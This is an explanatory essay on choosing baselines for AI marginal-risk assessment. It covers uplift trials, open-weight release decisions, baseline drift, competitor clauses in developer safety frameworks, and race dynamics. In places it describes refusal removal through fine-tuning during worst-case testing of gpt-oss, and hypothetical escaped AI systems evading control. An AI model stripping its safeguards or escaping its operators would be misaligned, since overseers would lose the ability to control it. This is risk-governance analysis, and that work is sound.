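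To fill in the column with AI, the researchers show experts a task from a standard AI test. They ask what each parameter would be if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve this task but nothing harder. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, giving the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. They then discuss and revise their answers. A computer draws values from the resulting ranges many times and calculates the total risk each time, which produces a range for the total. The researchers can then use the experts' answers to estimate a new model's effect from its test scores.

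A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. In one ransomware scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the risk were far higher than the simulated experts' estimates, in some cases more than ten times as high. Whether the estimates come from humans or models can therefore matter as much as the choice of baseline, which made an eightfold difference in the earlier invented example.

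The scenarios have a big advantage over a single probability of doom because some of their predictions are testable. According to the paper, if a model predicts ten times as much damage as in a world without AI, and recorded damage doesn't rise, something in the model is probably wrong. But a rise would not prove the model right, since the number of attackers and the quality of defences also change from year to year. For catastrophes that have never happened, there is no yearly record to check.

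### Keeping AI out of the baseline

Both methods depend on information from people who are not using AI, which is getting harder to find. In early 2024, researchers could create a control group by giving people a search engine and no chatbot. Search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page. Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block these answers and all known AI tools. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which omits the AI answers, but could not rule out that participants used AI elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this contamination of control groups among the main threats to such trials.

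Contamination makes AI look less useful than it is. If a share c of the control group secretly gets the full benefit of AI, then:

measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

Suppose 20% of people succeed with AI and 10% succeed without it. If a quarter of the control group uses AI, 12.5% of that group succeeds. The measured difference falls from 10 percentage points to 7.5, and the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

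Contamination probably doesn't explain the weak result in the laboratory trial. Only four of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI, and only occasionally. Even if all four had received its full benefit, the measured difference would have shrunk by about 5%, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. In the computer trial, any secret use of AI by the control group would mean the true uplift was even larger than reported.

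A bigger difficulty may be finding people who will work without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in its studies of software developers. In its first experiment, in early 2025, AI made experienced developers 19% slower. In a second, which began in August 2025, it again randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. This time more developers declined to take part because they did not want to give up AI for half their work. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

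The returning developers were now an estimated 18% faster with AI and the new recruits 4% faster, but both ranges included no effect. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some developers away. The biology trials show little sign of this problem so far. In the laboratory trial, 13 people with AI and 12 without it left early or missed too many sessions. But the participants were novices with no working habits to give up. Trials with expert biologists, who may come to rely on AI as programmers have, could be harder to run.

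In risk models, the baseline for a world without AI can already include AI's effects. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, one of the estimates for a world without AI draws on security alerts from early 2025, although the paper describes AI as already increasing the risk of cyberattacks. Any effect AI had on those alerts is part of the baseline, which makes the marginal risk look smaller. Assessors could use older data, but it would miss later improvements in defences that have nothing to do with AI.

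Even a control group that never uses AI is a poor substitute for a world without AI, because people in that world could still ask each other for help. The control group in the laboratory trial could read online forums but could not post questions, send emails or ask anyone for help. The AI group was under the same restrictions but could ask a model instead. Some of the measured uplift may therefore be help that a determined novice would otherwise have got from a person.

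Some developers account for a changing world with a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, as of May 2025, Anthropic's framework compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI's with the tools available in 2021. A fixed year guards against baseline drift, but the comparison becomes harder to test as time passes. Assessors can't give people in 2026 the internet of 2021, so they have to imagine how those people would have done with it.

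Some developers no longer use the internet as the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing model.

### Loss of control has no control group

A terrorist can plan an attack with or without AI, so researchers can compare the risk in the two cases. For loss of control, the marginal risk equals the absolute risk, because nobody can lose control of an AI system in a world that has none. This holds even when the resulting damage could have other causes. A storm can make a power grid fail in a world without AI, but an escaped AI system can't, so the entire risk of an escaped system causing a grid failure counts as added risk.

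For loss of control, a comparison therefore needs as much evidence as an absolute estimate. Assessors have no control group and no historical frequency to adjust. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence, because earlier systems may have lacked the ability to cause one. Assessors can still define scenarios and break them into steps, but they have to estimate every step from tests of the AI systems themselves. Such tests, like the self-copying tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, measure a system's abilities, but not how likely it is to use them against its operators' wishes or whether anyone would stop it.

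### Everything AI has added

The best argument for the no-AI baseline is that it alone counts all the risk AI has added. Suppose ten models appear one after another, and each raises the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. Measured against the models before it, each would stay under a limit of 0.05 points. A regulator using the no-AI baseline would see the full 0.40 points that the ten models have added. This baseline also counts the whole risk of loss of control, even after many developers have built systems that might escape.

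To get that total, assessors have to compare a world without AI with one that has all of it. The two large novice trials come close to this comparison because participants could use models from several companies. Anthropic's trials test Claude alone, so their results include any uplift that other models could also provide. Adding them to other developers' results would count that overlap more than once.

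The total should also include the ways AI reduces risk, such as by helping companies fix security flaws or scientists develop vaccines faster. Uplift trials leave these out because they give AI only to the people playing the attackers. A trial can therefore show that attackers have become more capable even if the overall risk has stayed the same or fallen.

A government deciding how many vaccines to stockpile needs to know the total risk that AI adds, because it has to prepare for every attack that AI makes possible, whichever company's model the attackers use. A regulator deciding whether to allow one more model, however, cannot undo the risk from models people have already downloaded.

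## What changes when existing open-weight models are the baseline?

The argument for using existing open-weight models as the baseline is that developers can't withdraw them after release. Mistral AI, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B in 2023 through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. Blocking a new model that lets attackers do only the same things as existing open-weight models would not take those abilities away.

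Assessors can observe this baseline directly, unlike a world without AI. They can download the existing models and run the same tests on them, or give them to a control group. It is harder to decide how well attackers could use them. An attacker can fine-tune an open model (train it a little further on chosen examples) and connect it to a web browser or other tools. Concordia AI and Z.AI, two Chinese organisations, recommend in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers assess an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. If assessors do this for the new model but test the existing ones as released, they set the baseline too low and overstate what the new model adds.

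The baseline also varies between attackers. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so a well-funded group may be able to run one that a lone attacker cannot. Differences in skill matter less, because one capable team can remove a model's refusals and publish the modified version for anyone to use.

### From a research framework to American policy

In February 2024, when governments were debating whether to restrict open models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for judging any particular kind of misuse:

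1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against whatever they add.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

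The researchers applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of attackers using open models to find software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use AI for the same purpose, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop.

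They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. They said this didn't make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk. The same gap in the evidence left others unable to show that the increase was small. The framework covers deliberate misuse but not AI takeover, and it offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

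The baseline in this framework is a world without open models, which its second and third steps describe, so it measures all the risk that openness has added. The US government went further and subtracted the risk from open models that already existed. President Biden had requested a report on open models in his executive order on AI, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments while preparing it. Commenters generally supported analyzing marginal risk. They included Meta, which releases open models, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which cited Kapoor and colleagues.

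NTIA's methods chapter, *AI Model Weights*, counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines. And it must come from future open models "over and above" those already released.

The test is demanding because a risk must meet all three conditions to count. Suppose a new model would bring the yearly probability of a catastrophe to 0.50% if its developer published the weights and to 0.45% if the developer kept them closed. Suppose also that the probability is 0.40% with existing open models and would be 0.10% with only search engines. Publishing the weights would then add 0.05 percentage points compared with keeping them closed, 0.10 compared with existing open models, and 0.40 compared with search engines. NTIA's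 method would count at most the smallest difference, 0.05 points, while a no-AI baseline would count 0.40.

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them, and it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. It also recognised that proof that a model is too dangerous to release might arrive only after its release, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. It therefore proposed watching closed models, which tend to reach a capability first, and called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway".

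President Trump later rescinded the executive order, in January 2025. Kapoor and colleagues had relied partly on the early trials by RAND and OpenAI, but the computer-based trial of 2026 then found a large benefit for novices. Some developers of open models have also become more cautious. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, still finds it unclear how much counterfactual risk they pose compared with closed models.

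### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the most detailed example of this kind of comparison in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss model. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates reveal little about what the model can do once someone removes the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release.

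They imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed o3 model, and the biology version also with three open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

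On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though usually by a small margin. It was about level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek's R1 at finding errors in published procedures. Its clearest lead was on a new test of troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures. On four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about three to five points more than R1 with a browser. Without the extra training or a browser, gpt-oss scored about the same as at least one other open model on most of the tests.

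In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, all the models, including o3, failed completely unless they received hints. OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 in this area, so the study does not measure how much gpt-oss adds to hacking risk beyond existing open-weight models.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology without significantly advancing it, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The comparison with o3 also mattered, because OpenAI had judged that o3 fell below its "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Since gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below that level too, regardless of which other models people could download. The decision would be harder for a model that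 reaches the High level but is no better than one already available, a case that probably did not arise with gpt-oss. The open-weight baseline would favour releasing such a model, while a limit on absolute capability would not.

Some of the study's weaknesses make the marginal risk look too large. The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training but tested the other open models without it, so those models' scores probably understate their worst-case abilities. Other weaknesses could make the marginal risk look too small. Better training data or tools might have improved gpt-oss's performance. The comparison also used only test scores, and a model that is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune could add risk even if it scored no higher than the others.

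### How small increases add up

Once OpenAI had published gpt-oss, it became part of the baseline for the next model. Another developer could now match its troubleshooting score and truthfully report no marginal risk, or score slightly higher and report only a little. Alaga and Chen warn of this baseline drift in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They also found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used, so readers may not notice when a company switches.

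Suppose a rule allows each release to add up to 5% to the current risk, and every release uses the whole allowance. After n releases:

total risk = original risk × 1.05ⁿ

If each release raises the risk by 5% over a baseline that includes earlier releases, twenty releases multiply the risk by 2.65 and forty multiply it by 7. A yearly probability that started at 0.10% would reach 0.27% and then 0.70%. If the allowance were instead 5% of the original risk, twenty releases would only double the total. This second rule slows the growth in risk but doesn't stop it. It expresses increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends.

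One critic of marginal risk objects that developers can get around a limit on the increase from each release by taking smaller steps. Under a 5% limit, a model that raised the risk by 20% would fail, but four successive versions that each raised it by 4.7% would all pass and produce the same total increase. This could happen even if the developer didn't intend to evade the limit, since companies release frequent upgrades for commercial reasons. The critic adds that the number of developers matters too. If one company raises the risk by 1% a month, the total grows by 13% in a year. If ten companies each do so, it more than triples. A limit on each release therefore does very little to control the total risk unless the number of releases is also limited. An alternative would be to limit the yearly increase from all developers combined.

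These calculations leave out anything that lowers the risk. Most new open models are less capable than the best existing ones and may add almost nothing to it. Defences can also improve, and if they cut the risk by 5% between releases, the total would hardly change. Nobody has measured the total well enough to know how much it has drifted.

But risk can drift upward even under a rule that allows no increase, because assessors cannot detect small increases. Even the eight-week laboratory trial of 2026 was far too imprecise to distinguish a 5% increase from none. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their scores were uncertain by several percentage points. Twenty developers in a row could each honestly report no measurable difference from the previous model, and the last model could still be far more dangerous than the first.

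Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially. They accept that comparing a new model with others can be informative, but say open releases must not depend on comparisons with earlier ones, a practice they call "bad risk management policy". They prefer limits on absolute capability, with a wide margin of safety for open models. One of their examples is a limit halfway to the level of a human expert.

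Raman and colleagues and OpenAI both start from the fact that published weights cannot be withdrawn, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after publishing the weights. Raman and colleagues distrust the comparison with existing models because every mistake stays in the baseline. Each argument has merit, but for a different decision. A government judging one model cannot change which models already exist. But when it writes a rule that will apply to the next twenty models, most of the future baseline doesn't exist yet, and the rule will help determine what goes into it.

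Wallace and colleagues also warn of drift and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives governments a similar warning.

### Medical devices and trains

American regulation of medical devices offers a partial test of whether such drift happens in practice. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can usually sell a moderate-risk device after showing the Food and Drug Administration that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The earlier device may have reached the market the same way, so a new device can be the last in a long chain of comparisons. Most manufacturers who use this procedure do not have to run a clinical trial.

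The procedure has let seriously flawed products through. In 2010 DePuy recalled the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that had entered the American market through 510(k) without a clinical trial, because too many were failing early and patients needed further surgery to replace them. This one case shows that a chain of comparisons can miss a serious danger, but showing that devices as a whole have become more dangerous would require failure rates along many such chains.

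Even so, the case should worry anyone who wants to regulate AI this way. Under the device rule, a new device is supposed to be as safe as the earlier one, so risk can only drift upward through differences that the comparison misses. A rule that let each AI model add 5% would miss the same kinds of differences and would also deliberately allow an increase each time. Surgeons could also stop using the ASR XL after the recall, whereas a developer cannot withdraw an open model.

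European transport regulators use a stricter-sounding comparison called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Williams and colleagues explain that it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway installing a new signalling system has to match the safety of the best current systems, and if those improve, the next railway faces a higher standard. The baseline still moves, but it is supposed to move only towards safety. If each new system were 5% safer than the last, twenty generations would cut the risk by almost two-thirds.

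The GAMAB rule suits railways partly because new equipment usually replaces old equipment. When a new open-weight model is released, all the earlier ones stay in circulation. The total risk of loss of control could therefore rise even if each model were as safe as the last, because GAMAB would limit the danger of each model but not the number of models.

For misuse, the rule could be very strict. If a new open model gives attackers nothing beyond what existing models offer, it adds no risk and passes. If it gives them even slightly more, it fails, unless its developer can show that it helps defenders by at least as much. OpenAI accepted that gpt-oss might add a little new capability in biology, so the model would probably have failed a strict version of the test. GAMAB, applied literally, would stop open models from improving at anything that mainly helps attackers. Some people would welcome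 this, but it is a much stronger policy than the phrase "at least as good" suggests.

### Stopping the drift

Supporters of the open-weight baseline can reply that ignoring existing models would waste effort. Safeguards cost money and make products less useful, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a company might reasonably ask why it should pay for ones that don't make the world appreciably safer. NTIA used marginal risk partly for a related reason, to avoid regulating open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

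How much effort would be wasted depends on how easily attackers can switch to an open model. Suppose a closed model and an open one would be equally useful to 100 potential attackers, but only 80 of them have the hardware and skill to run the open one. A filter on the closed model still stops the other 20. That is a fifth of the number it would stop without open models, which may or may not be enough to justify the filter. If all 100 could run the open model, the filter would stop nobody.

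Attackers can also combine models, so a filter may still matter if the closed model can do something the open one can't. Some harms involve no attacker, such as Williams and colleagues' example of models that offer harmful health advice. The number of people harmed then depends on how many use an unsafe model, so a safeguard on a popular product remains valuable even if a less safe one exists.

The argument about wasted effort is therefore sound for some safeguards, but it concerns what one decision can change and gives no reason to stop counting the total risk. A government could use the open-weight baseline to decide whether blocking a particular model would help, and a fixed baseline to track how much risk all models have added since a chosen date. The fixed baseline would only show any rise in that total, so the government would also need to set a limit on the total to stop it from rising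 further.

The table compares four possible rules, starting from a yearly risk of 0.10%. It assumes that developers use their full allowance under each rule and that defences stay the same.

| Rule for each release | Risk after 20 releases | Risk after 40 releases |
|---|---|---|
| May add 5% of the current risk | 0.27% | 0.70% |
| May add 5% of the original risk | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| May add 5% of the current risk, until the total is 50% above the original | 0.15% | 0.15% |
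| May add nothing | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The cumulative limit in the third row also deals with the problem of small steps, because an increase split across four releases uses as much of the allowance as the same increase made at once. Concordia AI and Z.AI propose a milder measure in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, under which developers would periodically review whether cumulative growth in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold for release. Such a review could catch drift, but a developer doing it alone would still have to decide whether to hold back a model when its competitors might not.

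A cumulative limit has its own difficulties. Someone has to measure the total against a baseline that gets harder to test every year, and keep a single count across all developers, since separate allowances would let the total grow with the number of companies. The limit also favours whoever releases first. Under the rule in the table, the first eight developers could each add 5%, but the ninth could add only about 1.5%, even if its model was no more dangerous than theirs.

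The limit might also come too late. If the open models already in circulation have pushed the risk beyond an acceptable level, refusing the next release will stop it from rising further but won't bring it down. Governments would then have to rely on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as faster vaccine production or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These take years to build, which is a reason to follow Alaga and Chen's advice and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

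## What changes when a rival's systems are the baseline?

A developer that measures its model against a rival's has to judge systems it cannot fully inspect, including some that don't exist yet. Several AI companies have described how they would do this in clauses that allow weaker safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. People argue that countries could do the same, mostly in less detail.

### What the companies' clauses allow

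In their October 2025 review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six of the frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred to competitors' models explicitly or implicitly. Some of the references are slight. Amazon's framework, for example, compares its models with existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Meta's goes much further and treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe scenario would not happen without that model. Read literally, this rule would classify neither of two equally dangerous models as critical, because removing either one would leave the other.

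Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning in any detail. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Later versions made this exception much broader. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

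OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025. In the September version, the company still allowed weaker security for a model that was no more capable than less secure public models, and it argued that some measures benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

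### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic dropped its clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the new policy depends on competitors more than the old one did. The company had committed to pausing if it could not implement the required safeguards in time. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

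The table compares the two policies for models capable enough to speed up AI research dramatically.

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Required safeguards apply | Must make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one are careful | Required safeguards apply | Must match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
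| A competitor has or will soon have one without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| Too little to tell | Required safeguards apply | No commitment to delay |

Under the old policy, Anthropic needed evidence of a careless competitor before it could relax its safeguards. It now needs evidence about its competitors before its strictest commitments apply, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack enough information. Anthropic is therefore free to proceed when it is uncertain about rivals, whereas the old policy kept the safeguards in place. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It also plans to maintain some protections, including those against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

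The new policy requires more openness about marginal risk. Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors if it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If its small contribution plays a major part in justifying the decision, the company's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report. Readers would at least learn that the small marginal risk adds to a large total.

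Anthropic may soon have to apply these commitments. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company said in a securities filing of 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. The filing does not name those models or say when they will arrive. The commitment for a company in the lead covers a model that Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop", so outsiders can't tell whether it applies yet. They would also need to know how close the competitors are.

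In September 2026, OpenAI was still using the framework that contains its clause. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra under that framework as its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

### Three judgements about a competitor

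Before a company can safely use a competitor clause, it has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. If it has an 80% chance of being right about each, and the judgements are independent, it has a 51% chance of being right about all three.

Companies struggle to judge the capability of even their own models. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not yet tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A year later, it estimated that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the level that would meet its research threshold. METR, which had seen the private version of Anthropic's risk report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks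 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A competitor would have had to judge this from public documents and its own tests of the public product.

Safeguards are probably even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them secret, and a competitor who tests the finished product may not notice protections that the developer added during training. Two developers can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so a missing filter is weak evidence that a system is less safe. Williams and colleagues warn that bias and competitive pressure can lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others. A company that makes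 either mistake is more likely to conclude that it can relax its safeguards.

Even a company that is right about the competitor's model may be wrong about the total risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three necessary conditions for the total to stay the same. Attackers must know about the unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

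Suppose 100 would-be attackers use a popular chatbot with good safeguards, and a less famous competitor offers an equally capable model with none. If 50 of them have heard of the competitor's model and 40 of those can get it working, the popular chatbot's safeguards still keep 60 people from getting AI help. Dropping the safeguards would raise the number of attackers with AI help from 40 to 100. The original 40 would gain a second model, which might succeed at a step where the first one fails. Publicly announcing the change, as OpenAI promises to do, could also alert more attackers to the competitor's model.

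The harm from accidents grows with the number of users. If an unguarded chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year with bad medical advice, a competitor's unguarded chatbot with 10 million users harms 100 people a year. If a company with 90 million users drops the same safeguard, its chatbot harms 900 more.

The reasoning is weakest for loss of control. Each poorly controlled system adds another chance of failure, so a second one can nearly double the risk unless the two tend to fail together. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped systems could exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than either would be alone. OpenAI's clause covers every dangerous capability its framework tracks, without separating misuse from other harms. But if the company strictly applied its own condition about overall risk, it could rarely use the clause except for misuse.

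Courts might also reject this excuse. Some courts would hold all five mines liable in the earlier asbestos example, and Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to one person's injury, as with fake sexual images. A company that adopted a safeguard and later weakened it would be especially exposed, because it could hardly argue it hadn't foreseen the danger.

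### Racing down and racing up

When several companies have competitor clauses, one careless developer can lower everyone's standards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor only partly prevents this. Suppose every company blocks 99% of dangerous requests until a newcomer blocks only 50%. A company that cut its own rate to 51% would still be more protective than the newcomer, but it would let through 49 times as many dangerous requests as before. If the newcomer then fell to 30%, the others could follow it to 31%, and only the judgement about total risk would stop them. Smaller cuts by many companies would produce baseline drift instead of a sudden fall.

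Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find a precedent in biosecurity, where people occasionally argue that one more laboratory adds little risk by studying a virus that others already study. But those laboratories operate under strict government oversight, which would limit how far standards could fall.

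Competition can also raise standards. A reputation for safety may attract customers and staff, and a company that acts early may find later regulation easier to meet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures. Still, Anthropic's policy includes an upward version of the competitor clause. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it does not promise to hold back its models in the meantime.

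Anthropic's example could also discourage others from making commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic says it cannot make.

### A rival that has the system and a rival that might

OpenAI's clause requires confirmation that a competitor's unguarded system exists, while Anthropic's 2025 clause also covered a competitor that was on track to build one. Governments need to make the same distinction between existing and expected systems. A government cannot remove a rival country's existing system by holding back its own. Whether the rival will soon have a system is a forecast, and the government's own decision can change the outcome because the rival may be watching what it does.

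Whether an existing system belongs in the baseline depends on the risk being estimated. A model that a foreign government keeps to itself gives terrorists no help, so domestic safeguards against terrorists remain as useful as before. But the same model belongs in the baseline for loss of control, because it could escape. The US government tests publicly available Chinese models, but it cannot test those that a Chinese laboratory keeps private.

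The earlier two-country example shows how much the forecast can matter. The yearly risk of catastrophe was 0.10% with neither country's system, 0.50% with only the leader's, 0.40% with only the follower's, and 0.55% with both. Suppose neither country has built its system yet, and the leader is deciding whether to hold back.

| Leader's forecast | Risk if the leader goes ahead | Risk if the leader holds back | Risk avoided by holding back |
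|---|---|---|---|
| The follower will certainly build | 0.55% | 0.40% | 0.15 points |
| The follower is 90% likely to build, whatever the leader does | 0.545% | 0.37% | 0.175 points |
| The follower is 90% likely to build if the leader goes ahead, and 30% likely if it holds back | 0.545% | 0.19% | 0.355 points |

The systems are equally dangerous in every row, yet holding back prevents more than twice as much risk in the last row as in either of the others. An assessor who treats the follower's system as a certain part of the baseline assumes that the leader's restraint would have no influence on the follower.

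### "They will build it anyway"

Restraint by the leader increases the risk only if the world is more dangerous when the rival alone builds a system than when both countries do. People who oppose restraint often argue that it only hands the lead to someone else, but restraint can reduce the risk even if the rival will build regardless. In the first row of the table, the follower is certain to build, and the leader still prevents 0.15 points of risk by holding back, because two dangerous systems are worse than one. If the follower's system alone brought the risk to 0.60%, perhaps because the follower was careless and nobody else was left to develop defences, the leader would raise the risk by 0.05 points by holding back.

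Anthropic makes this stronger claim about companies. It warns in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

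Amodei extends the argument to countries, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This fear is partly about who would hold power, and an estimate of catastrophe risk includes it only if the assessor counts authoritarian states gaining that power as a catastrophe. Two governments could agree on every accident probability and still disagree about whether restraint is dangerous, because each would count the other's lead as a catastrophe.

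Amodei's essay calls for slowing development, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also proposes pacing development, through joint action by the leading laboratories and intervention by governments. Both proposals assume that rivals' behaviour can change.

Critics reply that the argument is self-fulfilling when both sides use it. In an invented example, two countries each value the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers being better:

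| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **We go ahead** | 8 | 4 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, but a country does worst if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and going ahead is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is greater than two-thirds. If each government thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, both go ahead. Each then gets 4 instead of 10, and each can cite the other's programme as proof that it was right to go ahead.

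The reply doesn't work if a country would prefer to race even against a rival that had stopped. If the 8 in the table were 12, going ahead would be better whatever p is. The pessimistic forecasts would then be accurate rather than self-fulfilling, and more trust would not help. The governments would need an agreement with penalties large enough to change the numbers. An observer who sees two countries racing cannot tell which table describes them, since either could lead to a race.

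### An experiment with an AI race

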